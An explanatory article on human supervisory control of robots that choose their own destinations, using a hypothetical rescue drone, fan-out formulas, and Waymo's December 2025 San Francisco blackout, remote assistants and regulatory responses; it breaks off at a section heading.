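# Human control over robots that choose their own destinations

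## What it means to give a robot an objective instead of steering it

The driver of a remotely operated vehicle traditionally sits at a console, watches the picture from the vehicle's camera and steers with a stick or a wheel. Engineers call this piloting, or teleoperation. The vehicle does little of use once the driver looks away. With a growing number of robots, the operator (the person or organisation that sends the machine out and may step in later) instead gives the robot an objective, such as "search this valley", and software works out where it should go. Robotaxi fleets, planetary rovers, some ocean vehicles and some armed drones work this way at least part of the time.

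This arrangement has a long history in undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles for search and recovery and considered models of how a person supervises a partly autonomous machine. An operator who no longer steers still sets the objective and its limits, and can watch the robot and interrupt it. People disagree about whether that is enough control, partly because they are vague about what the operator has handed over. A hypothetical rescue drone helps show exactly what that is.

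### One drone, four kinds of command

Suppose a walker has not come back from a mountain valley by nightfall, and the rescue team has one drone with a heat-sensing camera. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) offers a way to keep track of who decides what. It sorts the decisions in flying an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV), or drone, into nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft stable. The next is navigation, which covers routes, arrival times and areas to avoid. The outermost is the mission, where somebody has to look at what the sensors return and judge what to do about it. If an inner loop fails, every loop outside it fails too, so the drone can't search if it can't stay in the air.

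A rescuer who flies a drone with a joystick has to steer it, keep it away from the rock face and look for a warm shape on the screen, all at once. These tasks compete for her attention. Cummings and colleagues linked numerous crashes of the Predator, an American military drone, to operators who overloaded themselves or attended to the wrong task.

Next, she could give the drone six waypoints, which are points on the map to visit in order. The drone then flies itself, holding its height and speed and correcting for wind, but the rescuer still picks every point and the path between them. A simple drone will follow that path even if it leads into a cliff.

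A rescuer who gives a drone only a destination ("go to the hut") also leaves most of the navigation to it. The drone may fly up the river or along the ridge, and it may go around a storm cell she hasn't noticed, but she still knows where it will end up.

When a rescuer gives a drone the objective "find the missing walker in this valley", she no longer knows in advance where it will go. Software chooses a place to search, such as the hut or the river, determines when the drone has looked long enough, and sends it to another place. The rescuer still decides whether to search, what area counts as the valley, how to weigh a likely but distant place against an unlikely one nearby, and when to give up.

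In 2007, Cummings and colleagues thought that the mission loop called for judgment and experience that automation generally could not supply. An objective command doesn't quite contradict them, because people still supply the judgment. The rescue drone's software runs a calculation about where lost walkers go, which people set up using numbers they entered. But they exercised that judgment before the mission, possibly in an office and possibly without this valley in mind, and a lot of the trouble comes from that difference in timing.

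It also helps not to read too much into the word "autonomous." In *Autonomy Reconsidered*, Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz collected roboticists' definitions of the word, including one under which an autonomous robot simply follows orders that leave the exact steps open. They contrast this with automation, a fixed pattern of action that runs whatever happens, as when a toaster heats every kind of bread for the same time instead of sensing how brown the toast is. All four commands to the drone are orders, but they differ in how many steps they leave open.

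### How a planner turns an objective into a destination

The software that fills in those steps is called a planner. In its simplest form, it lists candidate places, removes any that break a rule, scores the rest by what the drone might gain there minus a penalty for going there, and sends the drone to the one with the highest score. When new data arrive, it repeats the scoring.

Suppose there are three places in the valley for the drone to consider: a hut, a ford across the river, and a scree slope below the ridge path. From the walker's habits and the weather, the team estimates a 20 per cent chance that he is at the hut, 30 per cent at the ford, 40 per cent at the scree slope, and 10 per cent anywhere else. Each place's score is the chance that he is there, in percentage points, minus a penalty for each minute of flight. The team also requires the drone to return to base within 60 minutes,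 including five minutes to search each place. At the start, all three places meet this requirement.

| Place | Chance walker is there | Flight from base | Score if a minute costs 1 point | Score if a minute costs ½ point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | 20% | 4 min | 16 | 18 |
| Ford | 30% | 12 min | **18** | 24 |
| Scree | 40% | 25 min | 15 | **27.5** |

With a penalty of one point per minute, the drone flies to the ford. At half a point it flies to the scree, and at two points it flies to the hut, which then leads with 12 points against 6 and minus 10. The wording of the objective, the map and the estimates are the same in all three cases. Changing the penalty alone sends the drone to a different part of the valley, and the rescuer may never have looked at that number.

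With the penalty still at one point a minute, the drone searches the ford and finds nothing. If its camera would spot the walker there four times out of five, the chance that he is at the ford drops from 30 per cent to about 8. The other chances rise in proportion, to about 26 per cent for the hut and 53 for the scree. The hut is 9 minutes from the ford and the scree is 14, so the hut now scores roughly 17 and the scree 39, which makes the scree the clear choice.

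Yet the drone turns towards the hut. It has spent 12 minutes flying and 5 searching, and the scree would take another 14 to reach, 5 to search and 25 to fly home from, for a total of 61. That is one minute over the limit, so the planner rules out the scree. A constraint removes a place however high its score, whereas a cost only makes it less attractive and can be outweighed. Nothing has malfunctioned. The limit and the weight that the team set have together sent the drone to the place that is half as likely, and a rescuer watching the screen might well wonder why.

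A better planner would have scored whole routes and counted the loss of the scree before flying to the ford. *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017) describes a real planner of this kind for an earthquake, in which scout vehicles go ahead to find a safe road for a relief convoy. Human operators enter goals, constraints and policies. The planner uses a map divided into squares, each with an estimated probability that a vehicle can cross it and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. It scores a route by multiplying the probabilities of the squares along it, so a route of ten squares at 99 per cent each scores about 90 per cent.

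The "gain" that scouts in that design seek is information, not people or good roads as such. A scout earns reward for reducing the total uncertainty (statistically, the variance) over the squares it has orders to survey, and at each step it can go left, right or straight on. It therefore heads for the ground where the map has the least information, as Bush and Wang thought a human operator would. The software updates the map as measurements come in, and the convoy's route may change with it.

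Computing the best policy for a scout would take an unreasonable amount of storage, so the system approximates one in simulation before the mission and refines it on the way. Bush and Wang described the solutions as reasonable but not optimal. Their operator can watch the decisions, change the inputs, or take full manual control of selected vehicles. A separate module tracks the risk of each part of the plan and may prompt a human to intervene when that risk threatens to exceed a limit the user has set. Engineers were still testing this research project in simulation, so it is better evidence of how such a planner works than of how well operators can work with one in a disaster.

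### Supervisory control, and where the loop runs

The rescuer who sets an objective and then watches is exercising supervisory control. Cummings and colleagues, following Sheridan, defined this as a process in which a person interacts with a computer at intervals, receiving feedback from it and giving commands to whatever the computer is running. The machine continues to operate between these interactions.

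The best-known terms in the field describe how much a robot may do on its own. A person is *in the loop* if the robot cannot act until she approves. For example, a drone proposes flying to a hut and hovers until she presses yes. She is *on the loop* if the robot will act unless she objects, so the drone announces the hut and sets off while she can still veto the choice. She is *out of the loop* if she can neither approve nor veto the drone's choice once it is launched. Engineers call the first two arrangements management by consent and management by exception.

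These terms are widely used today largely because of the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against fully autonomous weapons, defined all three terms in a 2012 report. It counted some weapons with a human on the loop as "effectively out-of-the-loop weapons" because the supervision was so limited. A veto gives a supervisor no real control if they lack the time or the information to use it.

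DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, goes further in *The End of the Loop* and wants the American military to drop the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". He gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, including steering, she is in the loop. If it is only managing speed and distance, she is on the loop, because she is monitoring a machine that does this by itself. The label depends on how the process is defined, even though the driver, car and road are the same. He also objects that "in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of human involvement and draws attention away from the decisions people made when they designed and set up the system.

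The rescue drone supports DiNapoli's point. When it sets off for the hut, the rescuer is in the loop for the decision to search the valley, on the loop for the choice of the hut, and out of the loop for the swerve around a pine tree. No single one of these terms describes her relation to the drone as a whole. This seems a good reason to name the decision whenever one uses the phrase, but perhaps not to abandon the phrase, since the difference between approving, vetoing and doing neither is clear for any one decision. DiNapoli would replace it with "meaningful human control", but philosophers and diplomats also dispute what that standard requires.

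### How many robots one person can direct

Operators have a strong practical motive for giving robots objectives, because a person who can fly only one drone with a joystick could, in principle, run several if they only had to check on them occasionally. Roboticists call the number of robots one person can run at once *fan-out*.

The calculation needs two quantities, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, defined with some care. Neglect time is how long, on average, a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable threshold. Interaction time is how long, on average, she must then spend on it to bring it back to its best. Fan-out is the first divided by the second, plus one:

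fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each drone can search alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, a rescuer can manage 11 drones, because while one drone searches there is time to attend to the other ten.

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* had already derived the same quantity by taking the fraction of a person's time that one robot takes up, here 1 minute in every 11, and inverting it. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* defines it as activity time divided by interaction time, where activity time is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command. This version agrees with the others if the drone keeps working while the rescuer talks to it (11 minutes of activity, so 11 drones). If it has to stop and hover for its instructions, only 10 minutes count and the result is 10. The "plus one" in the usual formula is the drone she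 is currently dealing with, assuming it is still doing something useful.

All of these versions leave out waiting. Two drones may need help in the same minute, and one of them has to queue. Or a drone has stopped making progress and the rescuer hasn't noticed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time to the bottom of the fraction:

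fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With one minute of waiting, the rescuer's 10 minutes of neglect are divided by 2 instead of 1, and the number of drones she can manage falls from 11 to 6. A second minute reduces it to 4, even though the drones are just as capable and she handles each one just as fast. When Cummings and Mitchell put waiting times from a simulation into the formula, the estimates fell by between 36 and 67 per cent, and unnoticed problems caused the most delay.

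The corrected figure is still an upper limit, as Cummings and Mitchell intended, and not a prediction of how many vehicles a person could really control. The formula assumes that the robots are identical and independent of one another. It also treats interaction time as fixed, but Olsen and Wood expected it to grow with the size of the team, because the operator has to check all the robots to see which one needs help and then remember what that one was doing. In Olsen and Wood's simulated searches, users who didn't trust a robot watched it and redirected it early, so they left it alone for less time than it could safely have run.

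A long neglect time doesn't prove that a robot is good, either. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that making a robot slower can lengthen its neglect time. They also noted that a robot with more autonomy may take much longer to instruct, which matters particularly for objectives. If a drone can search unaided for an hour but the rescuer needs 10 minutes to define the area, the weights and the limits properly, fan-out is 60 ÷ 10 + 1, or 7, fewer than the 11 she could manage with the cruder machine. She can raise fan-out again by defining them carelessly, because that takes less time.

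### Four ways to lose control

"Loss of control" covers at least four failures. The operator may be unable to see what the machines are doing, predict what they will do, stop them, or answer for what they have done. Each failure can happen without the other three.

The rescuer can miss a problem because the drone has passed behind a ridge and its video has frozen, or because there are eleven clear video feeds and the rescuer is watching a different one. Cummings and Mitchell noted that operators can lose awareness under a heavy workload, and also under a light one through boredom and complacency, and that they could take from seconds to minutes to recognise a problem. Until they do, a stop button doesn't help because they have no reason to press it.

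The rescuer could watch the drone's whole flight to the hut and could have called it back at any moment, but she could not predict from the objective she had typed in that an unsuccessful search at the ford would put the most likely place out of bounds. With three places and one weight, a patient person can reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. That would be much harder with a map of thousands of squares and an approximate policy that a computer worked out in advance. Cummings and Mitchell warned that in a new situation, an operator may not understand enough to tell whether the automation is working properly.

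Stopping a robot can fail because the link is down or the command arrives too late. For a drone in the air, "stop" also needs a definition, since it could mean hover, land or fly home, and any of these can be wrong over a river in a storm. Stopping can also fail when the control itself works. Cummings and colleagues describe how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in the Iraq war, killing three people. The Patriot was running by exception, meaning it would fire unless its operators vetoed the engagement within about 15 seconds. The operators had confusing and often incorrect displays and lacked training on a very complex system, and they did not use the veto. Cummings and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. The operators did not stop the system because they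 did not see that it was wrong, so a longer countdown alone might not have saved anyone.

Accountability for what the machine does depends on people and institutions. Suppose the drone lands on a tent and injures a camper. The rescuer gave the objective, a colleague set the penalty per minute two years ago, a manufacturer wrote the planner, and the rescue service bought the drone and decided how much training to pay for. Even if all of them saw and understood everything, it may still be that nobody is accountable for the harm. DiNapoli observes that identifying a human's place in or on the loop gives people some comfort that somebody is ultimately accountable, but that comfort isn't always justified. A rescuer who had a few seconds to veto a landing she could not see is easy to blame, but it isn't obvious that she is the right person to blame.

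None of these four is a rebellion, because a rebelling robot would pursue an aim of its own against the operator's wishes. The rescue drone has no such aim, and at the hut it is following its instructions to the minute. Goodrich and colleagues use a thermostat to make a related point about autonomy. If it only has to keep a room from getting too warm, and the air conditioner is strong enough, it can succeed every time without human input, but that does not make it more than a thermostat. Olsen and Goodrich were blunter about the purpose of their field, writing that they wanted "effective servants" and had no interest in "alternate life-forms".

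To learn why the drone went to the hut, an investigator would need the penalty per minute, the 60-minute rule and the time the drone left the ford. If she suspected a rebellion, she would look for a motive in the machine instead.

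## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 and Waymo's remote assistants

A robotaxi carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The passenger names a destination, as the rescuer did when she sent her drone to the hut, and the car chooses the route and where to stop at the kerb. The operator is the company that runs the fleet, which in San Francisco is mostly Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet. Waymo gives its cars something closer to an objective, which is to serve anyone who calls for a ride within the area the state has approved.

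The cars' choice of where to stop causes a good deal of friction. Streetsblog NYC (2026), a campaigning news site, complained that they often pull into San Francisco's bike lanes to pick people up because Waymo programmed them to. According to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026), the city gave Waymo 8,309 parking tickets between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, compared with 589 in all of 2024. The fleet grew quickly over the same period, so the count doesn't show that the cars have become worse at choosing where to stop.

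Waymo can call an empty car back to a depot or tell it to pull over and park, and it did both on the night of the power cut. In its public accounts of that night, the company did not explain how its software chooses where empty cars wait on an ordinary day, so an outsider can't easily tell how much of the fleet's spread across the city comes from company policy and how much from a calculation like the rescue drone's.

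### 20 December 2025, hour by hour

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Most of the times given below come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions at the end of January. The city gave its account two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments.

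The first traffic signals went dark around noon. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns. In some cases the software also asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble with the dark signals for the first few hours.

City records show that dispatchers sent firefighters to the burning substation at 2:18 p.m. The first crew arrived two minutes later, found a Waymo car blocking traffic, and spent time moving it so that other units could get in. This does not quite contradict Waymo's account, since the car may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal. But from about 3 p.m. the city's 911 dispatchers were also calling Waymo's hotline for first responders. Waymo had started returning cars to its depot by then, though only because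 its own buildings had lost power. At 4 p.m. the company told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was still serving the city, according to the newspaper's reconstruction, which Mass Transit republished as *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at dark junctions. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets came across a disabled Waymo car on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to have the car moved and again at 5:55 to ask when Waymo's field team would get there. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

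While it waited, a building caught fire in Chinatown. At 5:32, dispatchers sent fire engines and messaged the robotaxi companies to avoid the area. They repeated the message at 5:37. The first unit reached the fire at 5:36, but a Waymo car standing across Grant Avenue blocked another. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

From the emergency department's building, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, at 5:46 that one of the company's cars was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire. Over three hours he sent her five messages with locations from Chinatown to the Inner Sunset, and she acknowledged the first with a thumbs-up.

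Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. It told the public a little after seven, when Mission Local (2025) was reporting groups of up to five Waymos stalled at corners across the city. The suspension did not clear the streets at once, and SFMTA found that reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Stopping new bookings does not free a car that is waiting for a remote assistant's answer, and Waymo let trips already under way continue. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, later told a city hearing that the company's protocol is to get riders to their destinations (The Voice of San Francisco).

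Some riders got out of their stopped cars. Fortune (2025) interviewed one of them, an engineer named Riva, who tried to reach customer support for about three minutes but gave up because so many other passengers were calling.

At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana texted the mayor that every location he had sent had been clear since before seven. She wrote that her staff had said they would tell him, and she apologised for the "disconnect". Service resumed the next day except where the power was still off.

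Waymo's cars stopped during the power cut for a defensible reason, but the company could not get them moving again fast enough. For most of an hour, the people who most needed a car moved could not reach anyone who could move it. This differs from the usual worry about autonomous machines, which is how to stop one.

### What the counts measure

The commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of them across 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. In over 96 per cent, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve the car manually, which happened at least 63 times according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of the 2 March 2026 city hearing.

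Waymo reasonably cautioned that its total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or by other people's erratic driving, and that the retrievals include cars parked out of the way of traffic. Without an expert reviewing each stop, the company said, nobody can be certain that the car needed help.

Three days after the outage, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* had given a more flattering figure, saying that the company's cars "successfully traversed more than 7,000 dark signals" that Saturday. This figure and the 1,593 stops can't be combined into a success rate, because a car that blocked a junction for ten minutes, got an answer from a remote assistant and drove across may well be counted in both. Neither figure distinguishes a two-minute stop from a forty-minute one, which matters a great deal when an ambulance needs to get through.

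The city's count is smaller and probably too low. SFMTA identified 42 incidents with a known location between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a stalled Waymo blocked a bus or tram, one of which ran 41 minutes late. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved themselves, while the city found at least four such incidents and suspected more, since crews don't stop to file reports during an emergency. The city also acknowledged that it could not always separate the effect of the cars from the effect of the blackout.

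Waymo has data that would settle much of this, including the length and place of every stop. At first it would not release even the total. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company's representative cited "trade secret" concerns at a CPUC conference on 9 January. Three weeks later Waymo voluntarily disclosed the total but reserved its right to keep such data confidential in future. At the March hearing its representatives still declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

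Based on public information, most of the stops were probably a nuisance, a few dozen were serious, and three directly hindered fire crews or an ambulance.

### People who answer but do not watch

The cars were waiting for people who work in what the industry calls remote assistance. Waymo insists in *Advice, not control* (2026) that these workers are not remote drivers. They do not continuously watch a car or a group of cars. In uncertain situations, the driving software sends them a specific question, and they reply with advice that it may use or reject. A special team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions and emergency services.

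As of 17 February 2026, about 70 of these agents, including the special team, were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars that gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per agent on duty. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

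A ratio of 43 cars to one agent is possible because the agents ignore nearly everything the cars do. They are out of the loop for almost every turn and lane change, but in the loop when the software requests confirmation at a dark signal. Waymo had set up this check in its early days, when the fleet was small, out of what it called "an abundance of caution". The check worked in smaller outages, but on 20 December it meant that hundreds of cars needed a person's approval at the same time.

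The fan-out formula treats robots as independent, so it isn't useful when a blackout causes the same problem for every car in the area. Engineers call this a correlated failure, in which many machines fail together because they share the same software or data.

### How fast a queue of cars builds up

If an agent needed 30 seconds to handle a request, 70 agents could handle 140 requests a minute. Waymo has not published the actual handling time, and its staffing figure dates from two months after the outage, so this calculation is only illustrative. With 3,000 cars, the agents would fall behind if each car sent more than about one request every 21 minutes (3,000 ÷ 140). If only the 829 cars that entered the affected area sent requests, the agents could keep up with about one request per car every 6 minutes.

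| Time per request | Requests 70 agents clear in a minute | Shortest sustainable gap between one car's requests, 3,000 cars asking | The same, 829 cars asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 280 | 11 min | 3 min |
| 30 seconds | 140 | **21 min** | **6 min** |
| 1 minute | 70 | 43 min | 12 min |
| 2 minutes | 35 | 86 min | 24 min |

The last two columns also give the longest possible wait. If each waiting car counts as one request, the queue can't exceed the number of cars. If all 829 cars were waiting at once and the agents answered them in order, taking 30 seconds for each, the last car would get an answer after about 6 minutes.

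This is too fast to fit what happened. Even if all 7,000 crossings at dark signals had needed an answer within a single hour, the agents would have received about 117 requests a minute, fewer than the 140 they could clear. The real system must therefore have had much less spare capacity than in this calculation. Perhaps a dark junction full of pedestrians takes far longer than 30 seconds to judge, or the rest of the fleet was keeping most of the agents busy. Fewer people may have been at work that Saturday, and a car may have sent several requests at one junction.

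The agents may also have answered requests in a poor order. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith, a legal scholar who writes on automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry lacks adequate ways to sort and assign requests when there are too many for the available staff, which could make delays compound beyond what a shortage alone would cause. Smith also noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the second car in a line does not help until an agent has answered the first. A system that handles each car separately may not account for this, and hiring more agents would shorten the queue without fixing the problem.

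Smith raised the more basic objection that a car which simply pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in Level 3 of the standard that grades driving automation, not Level 4. A Level 4 car must be able to deal with its own failures and reach a safe state without a human driver. On that view, the backlog was only part of the problem, because a better-designed car would have moved out of the way before asking for help, though that may not have been possible at a crowded junction.

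William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, drew the opposite lesson from Smith's. He told the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been free to act without the extra check. He may be right about dark signals, since the cars crossed thousands of them. Missy Cummings, whose work on drone operators produced the waiting-time correction to fan-out, wants to strengthen the human role. She told Reuters, in an analysis carried by the Cyprus Mail, that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup staff for catastrophic failures.

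### A wrong answer in Austin

The human check can also fail when an agent answers promptly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described such a case in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, but there was no crash.

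The car had stopped correctly and would have obeyed the law if it had stayed there without requesting help, but a remote agent's wrong reply got it moving again. Although Waymo describes the agents' replies as advice that the software can reject, the software followed this wrong reply to a question about something directly in front of the car's cameras. This is unsurprising, because engineers who design software to consult people when it is uncertain will generally want it to act on the answers.

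The Waymo was one of six vehicles that passed the bus that morning, and humans drove the other five. The case still matters because Waymo's cars had done this before. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December for a software update, but this evidently did not end the problem, since Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another pass in Austin on 25 March. The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause, and the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

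Agents also help in other emergencies. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came, according to the NTSB.

### What the companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published its conclusions from their replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The report is advocacy, and much of it is alarmed in tone, but the replies contain facts that the companies had not previously put in one place.

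None of the seven companies would say how often its cars ask for help. This is the most important of the five findings for judging whether a fleet can cope with a blackout, because the queue calculation cannot be completed without the request rate. Without it, the number of agents does not show whether they are idle most of the day or close to overload. Markey's office took the companies' silence as a sign that the cars may be less autonomous than advertised. That could be true, but a company might also have refused for commercial reasons.

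Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents overseas. Those agents, about half of its total, must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. The senator's office considers this dangerous because road rules differ between countries. It suggested that a missing American licence or a slow connection might explain the wrong answer in Austin. Neither explanation looks likely. The agent who gave the answer was in Michigan, and the delay in Waymo's connection to its American centres is typically about 150 milliseconds, which matters little when the car and the bus are both stationary.

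The report emphasizes these delays. Companies gave average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility gave a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The research it cites on the danger of 300-millisecond delays is about remote driving, and the report acknowledges that no study has found the delay at which remote advice becomes unsafe. Delay probably matters most for Tesla, which told the senator that its staff can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Several companies said that a car that cannot reach its agents in time will usually pull over. During the outage, Waymo's cars could contact the system, but it was too overloaded to respond, and some cars stayed in the junction.

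The last finding from Markey's office is that every company said its software would ignore a dangerous instruction, but that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The companies' actual statements differ in strength. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon" guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk, while Waymo wrote only that its system "can also reject" suggestions if it deems this appropriate. The Austin case is consistent with Waymo's statement, though it perhaps makes the statement less reassuring than it was meant to be.

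When Markey released the report on 31 March, he asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced legislation on where agents may work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting.

### The crash record

The available evidence still suggests that Waymo's cars are less likely to crash than human drivers. At the March hearing, Waymo's head of government relations for California said that its cars in San Francisco had 88 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers do. This is the company's own claim. Streetsblog NYC objects that the data do not show a benefit for a city as a whole. That is a fair point, but it does not contradict Waymo's claim, because a fleet can drive more safely than average and still be too small to change a city's totals.

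According to SFist's (2026) summary, a CNN investigation found that robotaxis may reduce many of the risks of human drivers while creating new ones, such as disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Crash statistics don't count a car stopped across Grant Avenue during a building fire, because there is no collision. One can therefore accept the 88 per cent figure and still think the outage was serious.

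The outage was one bad day in one city for Waymo, which drives over four million miles a week. But 911 operators took about 40 per cent more calls than usual that day, and the fire department 58 per cent more. Cars that share a weakness to blackouts stall together during one, unlike human drivers, who stall at unrelated times. Koopman told Reuters that an earthquake would have been a problem and called the outage "a shot across the bow". He and Cummings both want robotaxi companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

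### Who can order the cars to leave

The fire department could send a message and call a hotline, but it could not order the Waymo off Grant Avenue. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether and where driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates their passenger service. Cities have no say in either, although their fire crews and bus drivers have to deal with the problems the cars cause.

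Before the outage, San Francisco's agencies had pressed the state for greater transparency, performance standards and step-by-step deployment, but regulators had not adopted these, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Resolution No. 26-16* (2025). During another emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers sent several messages to avoid an area, then spent 38 minutes on five calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem after the mayor sent a text, and roughly the same thing happened in December.

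A state law known as AB 1777 lets first responders request a geofence around an emergency, a software boundary marking an area that the companies' cars must then avoid or leave. It also requires the companies to respond to emergency officials within 30 seconds. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who called the March hearing, contrasted this with the roughly 50 minutes that one dispatcher had spent on the hotline. The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site drawing on TechCrunch, reports that the 30-second requirement was due to begin in July 2026.

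A geofence lets officials directly redirect cars that are still moving, and would probably have kept some of them out of Chinatown. It would have helped less with a car already stopped at a junction there and waiting for an agent, because the car could not leave until the agent responded. The fire department's fallback is slow. Crews try hand signals, then the speaker on the outside of the car, and they take over and move the car themselves only if the company's representative cannot reposition it.

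SFMTA asked the commission to go further and make the companies write emergency plans in proportion to their fleets, consult the city about them, and test them in joint exercises. It also wanted local authorities to have access to data on stoppages. Waymo saw nothing in the outage that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. It also opposed any fixed response time for passengers who contact support, saying this would hamper innovation.

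The commission's staff took up a small part of the city's concern in May 2026, when they asked Waymo to describe how it protects riders during a major disruption before they would approve its expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit authority objected to the expansion, citing the December outage and the risk of stalled cars on its tram tracks. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved the expansion on 14 August and ruled the objection out of scope, because safe operation on the road is a matter for the DMV and local control for broader rulemaking. Each step follows from the current rules, but under those rules nobody has to answer a city's concerns about blocked tram tracks before the cars arrive.

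### Waymo's changes, and two later suspensions

Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars send fewer requests to remote assistants. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there treat the dark signals accordingly. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, told the hearing that the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so staff can learn of an outage without the mayor having to tell them. The company said it had also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritize urgent problems.

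In December agents approved crossings one car at a time. Under the new arrangement a person still decides, but makes one judgement about a whole district, and every car in it acts on that. This seems a clear improvement for a blackout, because cars no longer have to wait for an agent to approve each crossing. But if somebody draws the district's boundary wrongly, all the cars inside it will act on the mistake. The change also doesn't help in an emergency that nobody has thought to add to the system, when the cars will presumably go back to asking agents.

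Waymo's cars have since also had trouble with construction zones. In late May 2026, the company suspended freeway service in the Bay Area and three other places while it re-examined how its cars handle them, according to SFist. The fleet has kept growing, to over 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian site summarising an investigation by Fast Company. GSMinfo also reported that San Francisco now keeps robotaxis away from large events.

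On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets around the Bay. According to press reports collected in The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, one Waymo blocked traffic at a flooded junction at Oak and Cole Streets in San Francisco, and the water disabled another at Bayshore Boulevard. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand. It paused the service at around 11 a.m., with at least two cars stuck. During the blackout, it had not paused service until nearly six hours after the first signals went dark.

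## Experiments in which one person directs many robots

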